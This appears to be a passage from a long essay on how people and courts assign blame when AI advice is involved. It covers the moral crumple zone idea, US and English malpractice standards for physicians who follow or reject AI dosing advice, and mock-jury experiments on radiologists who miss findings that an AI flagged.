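This is close to what Elish describes. A manual mode increased the blame on the human and reduced it for the manufacturer, whereas in the shared-control studies only the machine's rating had moved much. It also gives manufacturers an awkward incentive, since a control that customers want but can rarely use in time may protect the company that installs it. (In the same research, most people wanted a manual mode even at a 10% higher price and with an AI that drove better than they did.)

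Even so, participants held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human in each of these scenarios. A manual mode narrowed that difference.

### When people blame machines and companies

People do not blame a machine less than a human when the machine acts alone. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each, and found that people blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same task. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six stories about a driver's mistake, and those who read about a machine driver assigned more blame than those who read about a human. So machines receive less blame in the shared-control studies only because a human shares control and also makes a mistake.

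Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied how people divide blame among an AI system, its developer and its user. Their three studies, with 1,153 participants, used scenarios in which an AI rejected a job applicant or classified an emergency patient as non-critical. In some versions the patient waited for hours and died. Participants blamed both the developer and the user heavily. A death mostly increased the blame on the user, while a discriminatory reason for the decision, such as the patient's sex, mostly increased the blame on the developer. An ordinary explanation of the AI's decision made no difference to whom people blamed, although some scholars hope that such explanations will make it easier to hold the right humans responsible.

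How much participants blamed the AI itself depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as the developer and the user, and did not excuse the developer as a result. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, also found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

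The "user" in Lima and colleagues' stories is a company or a hospital. People readily blamed these organisations for their AI, but the stories included no nurse or recruiter who could take the blame instead. The results are therefore weak evidence against the moral crumple zone. A fairer test would add a nurse who had glanced at the AI's classification and accepted it.

### Bank staff and ambulance crews

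Two studies from 2026 are about people at work rather than cars and their owners. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank's lending team, made up of either two people or one person and an AI. An internal investigation finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale of 0 to 100.

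Participants assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. The effect held for a trivial filing error as well as for serious harm. It also held when participants imagined themselves in the job, so they took on extra responsibility even though nothing in the story suggested that they were at fault. Part of the explanation was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, or less free to act outside the limits that others had set for it. This perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

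However, the scale has an important flaw because it offered only the two members of the team, so participants could not blame the bank or the AI's developer. If the AI can't bear responsibility and no one else is on the scale, the human's share is bound to rise. The researchers also did not register their analysis plan in advance, and the participants came from an online panel, so few are likely to have been loan officers.

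Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about an ambulance that drives itself without requiring the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers were similar for emergency journeys. The 18 who chose the crew for both kinds of journey assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility on average.

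The survey suggests that some professionals already expect to be held responsible for a machine they aren't driving, although the sample is tiny and the survey did not specify whether the crew could have intervened. Porter and colleagues recommend checking whether the nearest human operator has conflicting roles, and an ambulance crew might well have to treat a patient and watch the road at the same time. One respondent would leave the automated mode off if drivers might have to answer for accidents that happened during it.

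### What would count against the moral crumple zone

In experiments, people blame the machine when only the machine errs, and they often hold manufacturers and hospitals more liable than the operator. These findings refute the claim that people always blame the nearest human, but Elish never made that claim. Her own example of the Therac-25 technicians, who escaped blame, would contradict it.

A more plausible version is that people blame the companies behind the technology less when a human has nominal control, and that they don't blame the human less as the human's real control falls. The shared-control and manual-mode experiments both suggest that companies receive less blame when a human is present, but the gap was tiny in the national sample, so it is unclear how much this matters outside online panels.

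The moral crumple zone idea would also be weakened if people blamed operators less as their practical control shrank. The evidence on this conflicts. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) found that the blame people assign for an AI-assisted decision depends on whether they think each party was obliged to prevent the error and capable of doing so. This suggests that people consider how much control they think each party had. Beckers and colleagues found that ability had no such effect, perhaps because their participants thought Robyn's obligation to supervise mattered more.

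An experiment could separate these explanations by telling half the participants how often attentive, well-trained drivers fail in the same situation. If those participants blamed the driver much less, the problem would be that people don't know what supervisors can do, and expert evidence in court might correct it. If they still blamed the driver heavily when told that almost nobody could have prevented the crash, that would be much stronger evidence that people blame operators too much.

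## Eight scenarios for a physician who follows or rejects AI advice

Participants in these experiments could divide blame however they liked, but a court hearing a malpractice claim decides only whether the physician met the standard of care and, if not, whether that failure injured the patient. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this test to a physician who receives advice from an AI system. There was almost no case law on medical AI at the time, so they reasoned from general malpractice law.

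*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) uses the example of a patient with ovarian cancer. It describes the standard treatment as 15 milligrams of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. The AI system recommends either that dose or five times as much, 75 milligrams per kilogram. For a 60-kilogram patient, the doses are 900 and 4,500 milligrams. If the system recommends the high dose, it is giving *nonstandard advice*, meaning advice that departs from the current standard of care.

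The example is deliberately simple. The physician must choose one of the two doses. One is right for this patient and the other will injure her, but nobody knows which until afterwards. The AI's advice can be standard or nonstandard, and correct or incorrect, and the physician can follow it or reject it. That makes eight scenarios, with these probable results:

| AI recommends | The advice is | Physician | Dose given | Injury? | Physician liable? |
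|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Correct | Follows | Standard | No | No |
| Standard dose | Correct | Rejects | High | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard dose | Incorrect | Follows | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard dose | Incorrect | Rejects | High | No | No |
| High dose | Correct | Follows | High | No | No |
| High dose | Correct | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
| High dose | Incorrect | Follows | High | Yes | **Yes** |
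| High dose | Incorrect | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

In four of the scenarios the patient gets the right dose, so she has nothing to claim for. In the other four, the dose injures her. Whatever the AI recommended, the physician is liable if it was the high dose, because that falls below the standard of care, but not if it was the standard dose.

### Liability for following advice and for rejecting it

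Summaries of the article often mention only one of the two scenarios that lead to liability. In 2019, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that doctors may be liable if they give nonstandard care on an AI's advice and the patient is injured. It omitted the other scenario, in which a physician rejects correct standard advice. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* described both. Sánchez states the rule too broadly, writing that a clinician may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation or rejecting a correct one. In Price and colleagues' analysis, a physician who follows incorrect advice is liable only if the advice was nonstandard, and one who rejects correct advice is liable only if it was standard.

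Giving standard care is what protects a physician from liability. Leaving out the second scenario obscures this by suggesting that a cautious physician should distrust the AI. People leave it out because a physician who gives five times the normal dose on his own judgment, and injures the patient, would be liable even without AI. But the AI's correct advice may also make his position worse, because, as Dai and Singh point out, either side can use the recommendation as evidence in court. They therefore expect a physician who departs from standard advice to face more liability than one who had no AI, and a physician who follows nonstandard advice to face somewhat less. The yes-or-no answers in the table don't show these differences.

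The two physicians also differ in how much of the error was theirs. When a physician follows incorrect nonstandard advice, the developer and perhaps the hospital contributed to the error, so he may well be a liability sink. It would be hard to blame the system when a physician rejects correct standard advice, because the system gave him the right answer.

### Why the law favours using AI as confirmation

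In the table, the standard dose never leads to liability, while the high dose sometimes does. A physician whose only aim is to avoid being sued is therefore safer giving the standard dose, whatever the AI recommends.

Suppose the AI recommends the high dose and the physician thinks there is an 80% chance it is right. If he follows the advice, he has a 20% chance of injuring the patient and would be liable if he did. If he rejects it, the chance of injury rises to 80%, but he would not be liable. Rejecting the advice is legally safer even though it makes injury four times as likely. It would still be legally safer if he were 99% sure the AI was right.

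Price and colleagues conclude that the "safest" way to use medical AI, in terms of liability, is as "a confirmatory tool" (quoted in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). A physician can accept the AI's advice when it matches standard care and ignore it when it doesn't. This still has some value, because the software may find the standard treatment faster or bring up the relevant guideline. But a system that is better than physicians at choosing doses can improve on their choices only when it disagrees with them. If physicians reject its advice whenever it differs from standard care, patients lose that benefit and hospitals have less reason to buy the system.

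A physician who rejects AI advice mainly to avoid blame is making a *defensive override*. The analysis shows that the law gives physicians a reason to do this. It doesn't show whether they actually do, and most physicians care about more than lawsuits.

The incentive to reject nonstandard AI advice is not always harmful. If such advice were right only one time in ten, a patient would want her physician to reject it, and most people would welcome a rule that discourages doctors from quintupling the dose of a cancer drug because software suggested it. The problem is that the incentive does not weaken as the system improves.

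The risk of losing in court is also smaller than the table implies. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) reviews research on real malpractice trials and reports that patients win only about half of the cases that independent medical reviewers think they should win. A "yes" in the last column therefore means that the physician faces a serious risk of losing.

### When the standard treatment is unclear

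The analysis assumes that everyone knows what the standard treatment is. That is plausible for a fivefold difference in dose, but Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of new American guidance on malpractice, argues that many medical decisions are less clear. Patients vary in ways that make treatment hard to standardise, so there may be no prevailing practice to compare with. Even where there is one, expert witnesses often don't know what proportion of doctors follow it. Peters cites a physician-lawyer who suggested that finding out would take a national survey. Official guidelines don't establish the prevailing practice either, since studies have found that nearly half of physicians do not follow them.

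Under the "two schools of thought" or "respectable minority" doctrine, American courts generally do not find a physician negligent for using an approach that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. If some competent oncologists already gave the high dose to patients like this one, the two scenarios that lead to liability might no longer do so.

The table fits diagnosis less well than treatment. In the mammogram example, the software marked a patch as suspicious. The standard of care governs how carefully the radiologist must look and what he should notice, but it doesn't specify whether this patch is cancer. The mark therefore can't be classed as standard or nonstandard advice, as a dose can, and neither agreeing with it nor overruling it automatically protects him.

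### Custom and the 2024 restatement

The table also relies on the traditional American rule that custom, or what physicians usually do, defines the standard of care. In other trades, following common practice is not a complete defence. Judge Learned Hand gave the reason in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. According to Peters, courts held physicians to the same rule as other trades at the start of the twentieth century, then deferred more to them as the profession's status rose. The courts reasoned that lay juries should not condemn a practice that most doctors follow, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients ahead of profit.

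Some states still defer heavily to custom. In 2017, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a decision stating that customary care need not be "scientifically tested or proven effective". Under that rule, a physician who rejects correct nonstandard advice is safe from liability even if strong evidence supports the advice.

But the rule was weakening long before medical AI arrived. By 2000, Peters had counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard, which judges physicians by what a reasonable physician would have done instead of what physicians usually do. Many courts that still refer to custom let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without showing that it was common.

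Peters objects to custom mainly because it threatens doctors who adopt better methods early and protects those who keep using obsolete ones. His example is radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Cancer doctors were so confident in it that they prevented clinical trials for decades, but the operation turned out to be worthless.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. *Medical Malpractice Coming Changes and Their Impact on Psychiatry* (Kaye and Appelbaum, 2025) compares the new wording with the old. The Institute used to define the standard of care as the skill and knowledge "normally possessed" by members of the profession, and now defines it as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Other physicians still set the standard, but it now depends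 on what they consider competent, which may differ from what most of them do.

The change is smaller than it could have been. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard. The strongest opposition came from the plaintiffs' side, which thought this gave custom too much weight. The drafters removed the presumption, but their comments still describe prevailing practices as usually competent.

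They also distanced themselves from *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the best-known case in which a court overrode medical custom. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. The court still found a doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman, who went blind. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the restatement's comment that the decision "is regarded as anomalous".

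For the cancer patient, the new wording matters most if her physician rejects correct nonstandard advice and the standard dose injures her. She would almost certainly lose under a strict custom rule, but under the restatement she could win if an expert testified that competent oncologists no longer considered the standard dose adequate for someone in her condition. The AI's recommendation would not be enough, because the test is what her physician's peers regard as competent. David Simon, a law professor interviewed in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), doubts that courts will soon accept an AI's output as proof of the standard of care. He thinks the AI would already have to be the standard of care for that to happen.

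The restatement's rule on official guidelines favours physicians. Evidence that a physician followed an authoritative guideline can support a finding that he met the standard of care, but a patient can't use the guideline to establish that he breached that standard. Suppose a cancer society's guideline endorsed the AI system's dosing advice. A physician who followed the guideline and gave the high dose would have a better defence, while one who ignored it would not be negligent for that reason alone.

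The American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on malpractice also covers agreements to take a nonstandard approach to care, so it might matter whether the patient had agreed to an unusual dose. It is not yet clear how much of the volume courts will adopt. Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported opinions on it as of March 2025.

### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

English law does not require doctors to do what most of their colleagues do. The patient in *Bolam* suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the staff had given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. A physician who follows an AI's nonstandard advice could use the same defence if responsible oncologists would also have given the high dose,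 even if it is not the usual one.

*Bolitho* limits this defence. A child died after doctors failed to intubate him (put a tube into his airway). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that not intubating was a reasonable professional judgment. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that expert opinion has the logical basis the law requires only if the experts have weighed the practice's risks and benefits.

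Experts defending the high dose would therefore have to explain why it was worth the risk for this patient. That could be difficult if they knew only that the system is usually right. Berz warns that a system can outperform doctors overall while systematically harming patients from a minority group. A physician needs some way to tell whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

*Bolitho* could also count against a physician who rejects the AI's advice. If strong evidence showed that the advice helps patients like this one, experts who defended the standard dose without considering that evidence would not have weighed the risks and benefits either. English judges have already examined doctors' failure to use available technology. In *Marriott* (1999), a general practitioner did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital for further tests. The court found the decision indefensible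 because a serious problem, though unlikely, could have had very grave consequences.

Guidelines can count against English doctors more easily than the restatement would allow. Berz explains that following guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guidance is clearly flawed, while departing from an established protocol calls for an explanation. An English court could therefore more plausibly hold a physician liable for rejecting an AI's correct but nonstandard dosing advice without giving a reason, at least if NICE had recommended that doctors use the system's advice.

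A claim could also be based on what the physician told the patient. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors in the UK have had to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A physician who gave five times the usual dose without explaining its risks could be liable if the patient would have refused that dose after hearing them, even if the dose itself was a defensible choice.

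### How AI could change the standard of care

All of this assumes that following AI advice is not itself part of the standard of care, which still seems right for most of medicine. Sánchez wrote in October 2026 that AI use is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. In focus groups described by Medical Economics, 18 American and European surgeons did not think AI was part of the current standard but often expected it to become so. The UK legal statement's example of a radiologist criticised for not using an effective cancer-detecting system suggests that AI may become part of the standard sooner in imaging.

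There are few cases to learn from. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had centered on AI. In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to the September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

Price and colleagues expect that relying on AI will first become a defence for physicians who depart from standard care. They expect physicians to become liable for rejecting the AI's advice only much later, if at all. The respectable minority doctrine helps to explain this order. Once enough competent physicians follow an AI system, following it becomes an accepted practice, but the doctrine also protects physicians who stay with the older treatment for as long as a respectable minority does.

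Dai and Singh analyse a more radical possibility, in which the AI's recommendation replaces the old standard and physicians are liable for harm whenever they depart from it. The next table compares the possibilities in the four scenarios where the patient is injured.

| What the physician did | Custom sets the standard | Following AI is also accepted | AI advice is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
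| Rejected correct standard advice | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Followed incorrect standard advice | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Rejected correct nonstandard advice | Not liable | Not liable | **Liable** |
| Followed incorrect nonstandard advice | Liable | **Not liable** | **Not liable** |

The middle possibility gives physicians the most freedom. When the AI recommends the high dose, the physician can choose either dose without fear of liability, so he can decide based on what seems best for the patient. But a patient injured by either choice would have no claim against him and would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer.

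If AI advice became the standard, the incentive would reverse. The safest choice for physicians would always be to follow the AI, even when they had good reason to think it was wrong. That would encourage *defensive compliance*, following AI advice mainly to protect oneself from blame. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis, and worried that physicians would then lose the skill to notice when the machines failed. The doctrine that protects older practices makes such a requirement less likely in the near future. Dai and Singh's mathematical model suggests that making AI the standard would lead physicians to use AI more appropriately for some patients and less appropriately for others.

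The change will probably happen at different speeds in different specialties. Simon expects it to come "in fits and starts" and to depend on how a product reached the market and how many physicians use it. Smaller practices may not be able to afford the systems that large hospitals treat as normal. The restatement gives them some protection, because under it the resources available in a location or practice are relevant to what is reasonable.

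Gerke, who co-wrote the original article, told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI to confirm a decision is still the safest approach for now. She added that AI might be closer to the standard of care than people think. She cited an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), in which potential jurors were fairly sympathetic to physicians who followed nonstandard advice.

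Even where AI becomes part of standard care, courts are unlikely to excuse a physician who follows every recommendation. If a system recommended a high dose of thalidomide, which is well known to cause severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman's mild nausea, following the advice would be negligent however good the system's record was. Courts would therefore have to decide how much checking a competent physician should do. This decision will be hardest when a system gives no reasons for its advice, since the physician may have little to check it against except the older standard of care.

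## Mock-jury experiments on doctors who agree or disagree with AI

In US malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether the physician met the standard of care. Most claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate based on what a jury would probably decide. Because so few real cases involve medical AI, researchers have described invented ones to ordinary adults and asked them to judge the physician.

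### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Tobia and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in March 2020, using the ovarian cancer case from Price and colleagues' legal analysis. The hospital's AI system, which has the necessary approvals and is in routine use, recommends either the standard dose or the high one. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in all four versions. These versions match the four of the table's eight scenarios that involve an injury.

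The sample resembled the American population in age, race and sex. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded 704, nearly all for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the story. Each of the remaining 1,356 had read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. These are the average ratings, with the 2020 figure first:

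| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 / 5.45 | 4.55 / 5.03 |
| High | 5.09 / 5.16 | 3.87 / 4.74 |

Under the legal analysis, only the dose should matter, so physicians in the top row, who gave the standard dose, should be safe from liability whatever the AI recommended. In 2020, participants rated physicians about 0.7 points higher for giving standard care, but about 1.2 points higher for doing what the AI recommended. A physician who accepted the AI's high dose therefore got a better rating (5.09) than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose (4.55), the reverse of the legal prediction.

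That reversal was small and was not replicated in 2023, when the two ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a gap that could easily be chance. In both experiments, rejecting nonstandard advice gave the physician no detectable protection, although legally it should. Accepting standard advice was better than rejecting it both times, but the difference shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern persisted through several years of rapid change in AI and in attitudes towards it, but its weakening also matters to lawyers advising doctors.

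Tobia and colleagues checked whether the average ratings came from two separate groups, one that cared only about standard care and one that cared only about the AI. The ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, and most participants (77%) rated both factors at or above the middle of an importance scale.

Participants' answers followed the same pattern when they were asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision. Tobia and colleagues think this suggests that the results extend to states where custom defines the standard of care. But the participants had to guess what most oncologists do, whereas expert witnesses would tell a real jury. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* quotes Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, on the possibility that accepting AI advice "is the new standard". Jurors may already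 think so, but courts have not adopted that standard.

The 2020 experiment also can't show how many participants would have found the physician liable, because it collected ratings rather than verdicts. All but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling the physician's decision reasonable even when it departed from standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues also tested people in Germany, where courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. They asked 248 physicians at four university hospitals to judge the same story as if they were the expert. These physicians were more lenient than American laypeople, and rated accepting the AI's nonstandard advice as highly as accepting its standard advice. Their lowest average rating, 5.31, was for rejecting standard advice. Among 1,358 German laypeople,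 standard care mattered more than the AI's recommendation. The physicians may have had less court experience than appointed experts, but their answers don't suggest that medical training makes people more suspicious of a colleague who follows an AI.

### A missed bleed and a missed tumour

Every version of the dose experiment included an AI, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing with an AI protects a physician or disagreeing with it exposes one. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University included a group without AI in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They used two stories about a radiologist who misses something on a scan and is sued. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a brain bleed and 682 about lung cancer.

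The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States, to one of five versions of the case. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that a single question decided the result: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the person bringing the claim.

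| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Leaving aside the error rates, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff was about 17 points higher when the AI had caught the bleed the radiologist missed than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was 6 points lower than with no AI, which could be due to chance. The lung cancer case showed the same pattern. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty" and says its size surprised the researchers.

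This suggests that the difference between accepting and rejecting advice in the dose experiment may be mostly a penalty for rejecting good advice, and only slightly a reward for following bad advice. The comparison is loose, because choosing a dose is a different task from spotting a bleed, and the dose experiment used a rating scale.

The experiment does not show that radiologists are legally safer without AI, because it starts from a missed bleed and a good system should prevent some of those. In the worst case for the radiologist, the AI caught every bleed that the radiologist still missed, and the chance of losing is 72.9%, compared with 56.3% without AI. If each miss is equally likely to reach a jury, the radiologist would break even if the AI cut the number of misses by 23%, since 77 misses at 72.9% lead to about as many defeats as 100 at 56.3%.

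### What an error rate tells a juror

Participants in two of the five groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. One group, whose AI had caught the abnormality, learned that its *false discovery rate* was 50%, meaning that half the scans it flagged were normal. The other, whose AI had missed the abnormality, learned that its *false omission rate* was 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it passed as clear contained the abnormality.

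Suppose an AI checks 1,000 head scans with these results:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Passed as clear | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Half of the 100 flagged scans show no bleed, so the false discovery rate is 50%. Of the 900 scans the AI did not flag, 9 show a bleed, so the false omission rate is 1%.

In the brain bleed story, learning that half of the AI's flags are false reduced the share siding with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%, which is no worse for the radiologist than having no AI. Learning that the AI rarely misses a bleed reduced it from 50.0% to 34.0%. In the lung cancer story, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points, which could be chance with about 136 people in each group, so the good evidence that disclosing error rates helps the radiologist comes only from the brain bleed story. The researchers think the results may have differed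 because participants saw the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is "magic", and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the false discovery rate well, but the effect of the false omission rate less well, because a rate of 1% makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a false omission rate of 20%. If Bernstein is right, that should help the radiologist at least as much as the 1% rate did, because it also reminds participants that AI makes mistakes. But participants could no longer infer from the AI's miss that the bleed was especially hard to see.

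A plaintiff's lawyer could also use the 50% figure against the radiologist. In the example, 59 of the 1,000 scans contain a bleed, so a flag raises the chance of one from about 6% to 50%, which is arguably good reason to look again. The lawyer might also point out that the AI flagged only 50 of the 941 scans without a bleed, or about 5%, which makes the same system sound far more trustworthy. Participants in the experiment heard only one number, and nobody disputed what it meant.

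Choosing which error rate to disclose is hard because these rates change with how common the disease is. In the earlier mammogram example, the false discovery rate was 91% and the false omission rate was 0.1%. The false omission rate also depends on which missed cancers researchers count. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports a rate of 0.17% for software that rules out mammograms as clear, but this counts only the 141 cancers that the software missed and radiologists caught. Including the 82 that both missed would raise the rate to about 0.26%. A fair trial would need figures from patients like the plaintiff, which the hospital may not have collected.

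### Reading the scan once or twice

A hospital can also decide whether radiologists look at a scan before or after they see the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether this order matters to jurors. Their paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in its final form in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, so they order a brain scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

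In the single-read version, the radiologist sees the AI's flag and then reads the scan once. In the double-read version, the radiologist reads the scan before and after seeing the flag, and reaches the same wrong conclusion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances. That wording is close to the traditional custom rule.

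After a single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double read. The difference is 22 points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33 given the sample sizes. The double-read result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the 2025 study, so reading twice may remove the AI penalty. But this compares two different sets of people, because the new study had no group without AI.

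The result is a little surprising, since the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort. They may also have thought that a radiologist who had already formed an independent opinion was not simply dismissing the warning. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the researchers did not study the reasons. The two versions differ both in the number of readings and in whether the first came before the AI's result, and the researchers accept that the early reading may explain the result. A third group, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the flag, would help show which difference matters.

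Reading every scan twice takes time, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls this a trade-off that each practice must weigh for itself. Often the hospital will make that choice and the radiologist will face the legal consequences. A hospital that saves time by having radiologists read each scan only once, after the AI, may make them easier to sue. If it pays for a second reading, a jury may never hear about the first one unless the hospital records it.

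The experiment measured blame, not accuracy, and the patient suffers the same brain damage in both versions. Bernstein thinks some ways of combining radiologists and AI probably improve diagnosis, but researchers need to test them with radiologists reading real scans. If a double read made jurors more forgiving without catching more bleeds, it would help the defence but not patients. It is also unknown whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses the bleed too.

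In a June 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who used an AI brain-bleed detector were concerned about their legal position when they overrode it. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The mock-jury results suggest that doctors may follow AI to protect themselves legally, whereas the legal analysis of nonstandard advice suggested that they may override it for the same reason.

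But the radiology stories only involve missed disease. A radiologist who accepted a false alarm from the AI could also harm the stroke patient, because doctors might then withhold a drug the patient needed. If jurors judged that mistake just as harshly, agreeing with the AI would be less safe for the radiologist than these experiments suggest.

### From a survey answer to a verdict

Participants knew the outcome before they judged the physician, and such knowledge affects even experts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of research on radiologists' mistakes, describes a 1993 study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had seemed clear. Radiologists who reread those mammograms without knowing the outcome found signs of cancer in 41% of them. When they knew, they found signs in 75%. Hindsight therefore makes the experiments a poor guide to whether the physician deserved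 to lose, but it doesn't make them worse at predicting trials, because real jurors also know the outcome.

The experiments also give participants hindsight about the AI. Because the patient always comes to harm, every physician who rejects the AI's advice in these stories has rejected good advice. Participants never read about a radiologist who correctly dismissed hundreds of false flags before getting one wrong. In the dose experiment, every physician who accepts the advice has accepted bad advice, so the results can't show whether participants valued following the AI's advice or excused a mistake that the AI had also made.

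Real trials also have opposing experts. One might testify that most radiologists would have missed this bleed, and the other that a trainee should have seen it. Tobia and colleagues wonder whether jurors would generally defer to the expert who favours following AI. An experiment can't test this with a story that has no experts. Testimony about the scan could easily matter more to a jury than what the AI flagged.

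Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the AI penalty larger. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 56.3% chance of favouring the plaintiff, as in the brain bleed story without AI. About 56% of juries would then start with at least seven jurors favouring the plaintiff. If each juror's chance is 72.9%, as it was when the AI caught the bleed, about 92% of juries would. If juries usually reach the verdict their first majority favoured, a 17-point difference for individual jurors becomes a 36-point difference for juries. Deliberation could also reduce the penalty if a single juror who understands false discovery rates persuades the other eleven.

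The differences between the groups are more trustworthy than the percentages, since everyone who read the same story faced the same artificial conditions. The percentages shouldn't be read as the chance of losing a real case. More than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when the story had no AI in it, whereas patients in real trials often lose even strong cases. The stories all involve death or serious injury, and the radiology review cites research showing that the results of malpractice suits often depend more on how badly the patient was hurt than on whether anyone was negligent. The participants' decisions also didn't take money from a real doctor or deny it to a real family.

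The radiology experiments also put only the physician on trial. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm from generative AI, none of them about doctors, and let them divide the fault. At first 36% assigned some of it to the AI itself. After being told that an AI can't legally be at fault, the jurors often moved that share to the person who had used it or to the victim, as well as to the company that had deployed it. The radiology experiments can't show how jurors would divide the blame, because they asked a yes-or-no question about one defendant. A participant who thought the radiologist slightly careless and the hospital or the developer mostly to blame would have had to answer "no".

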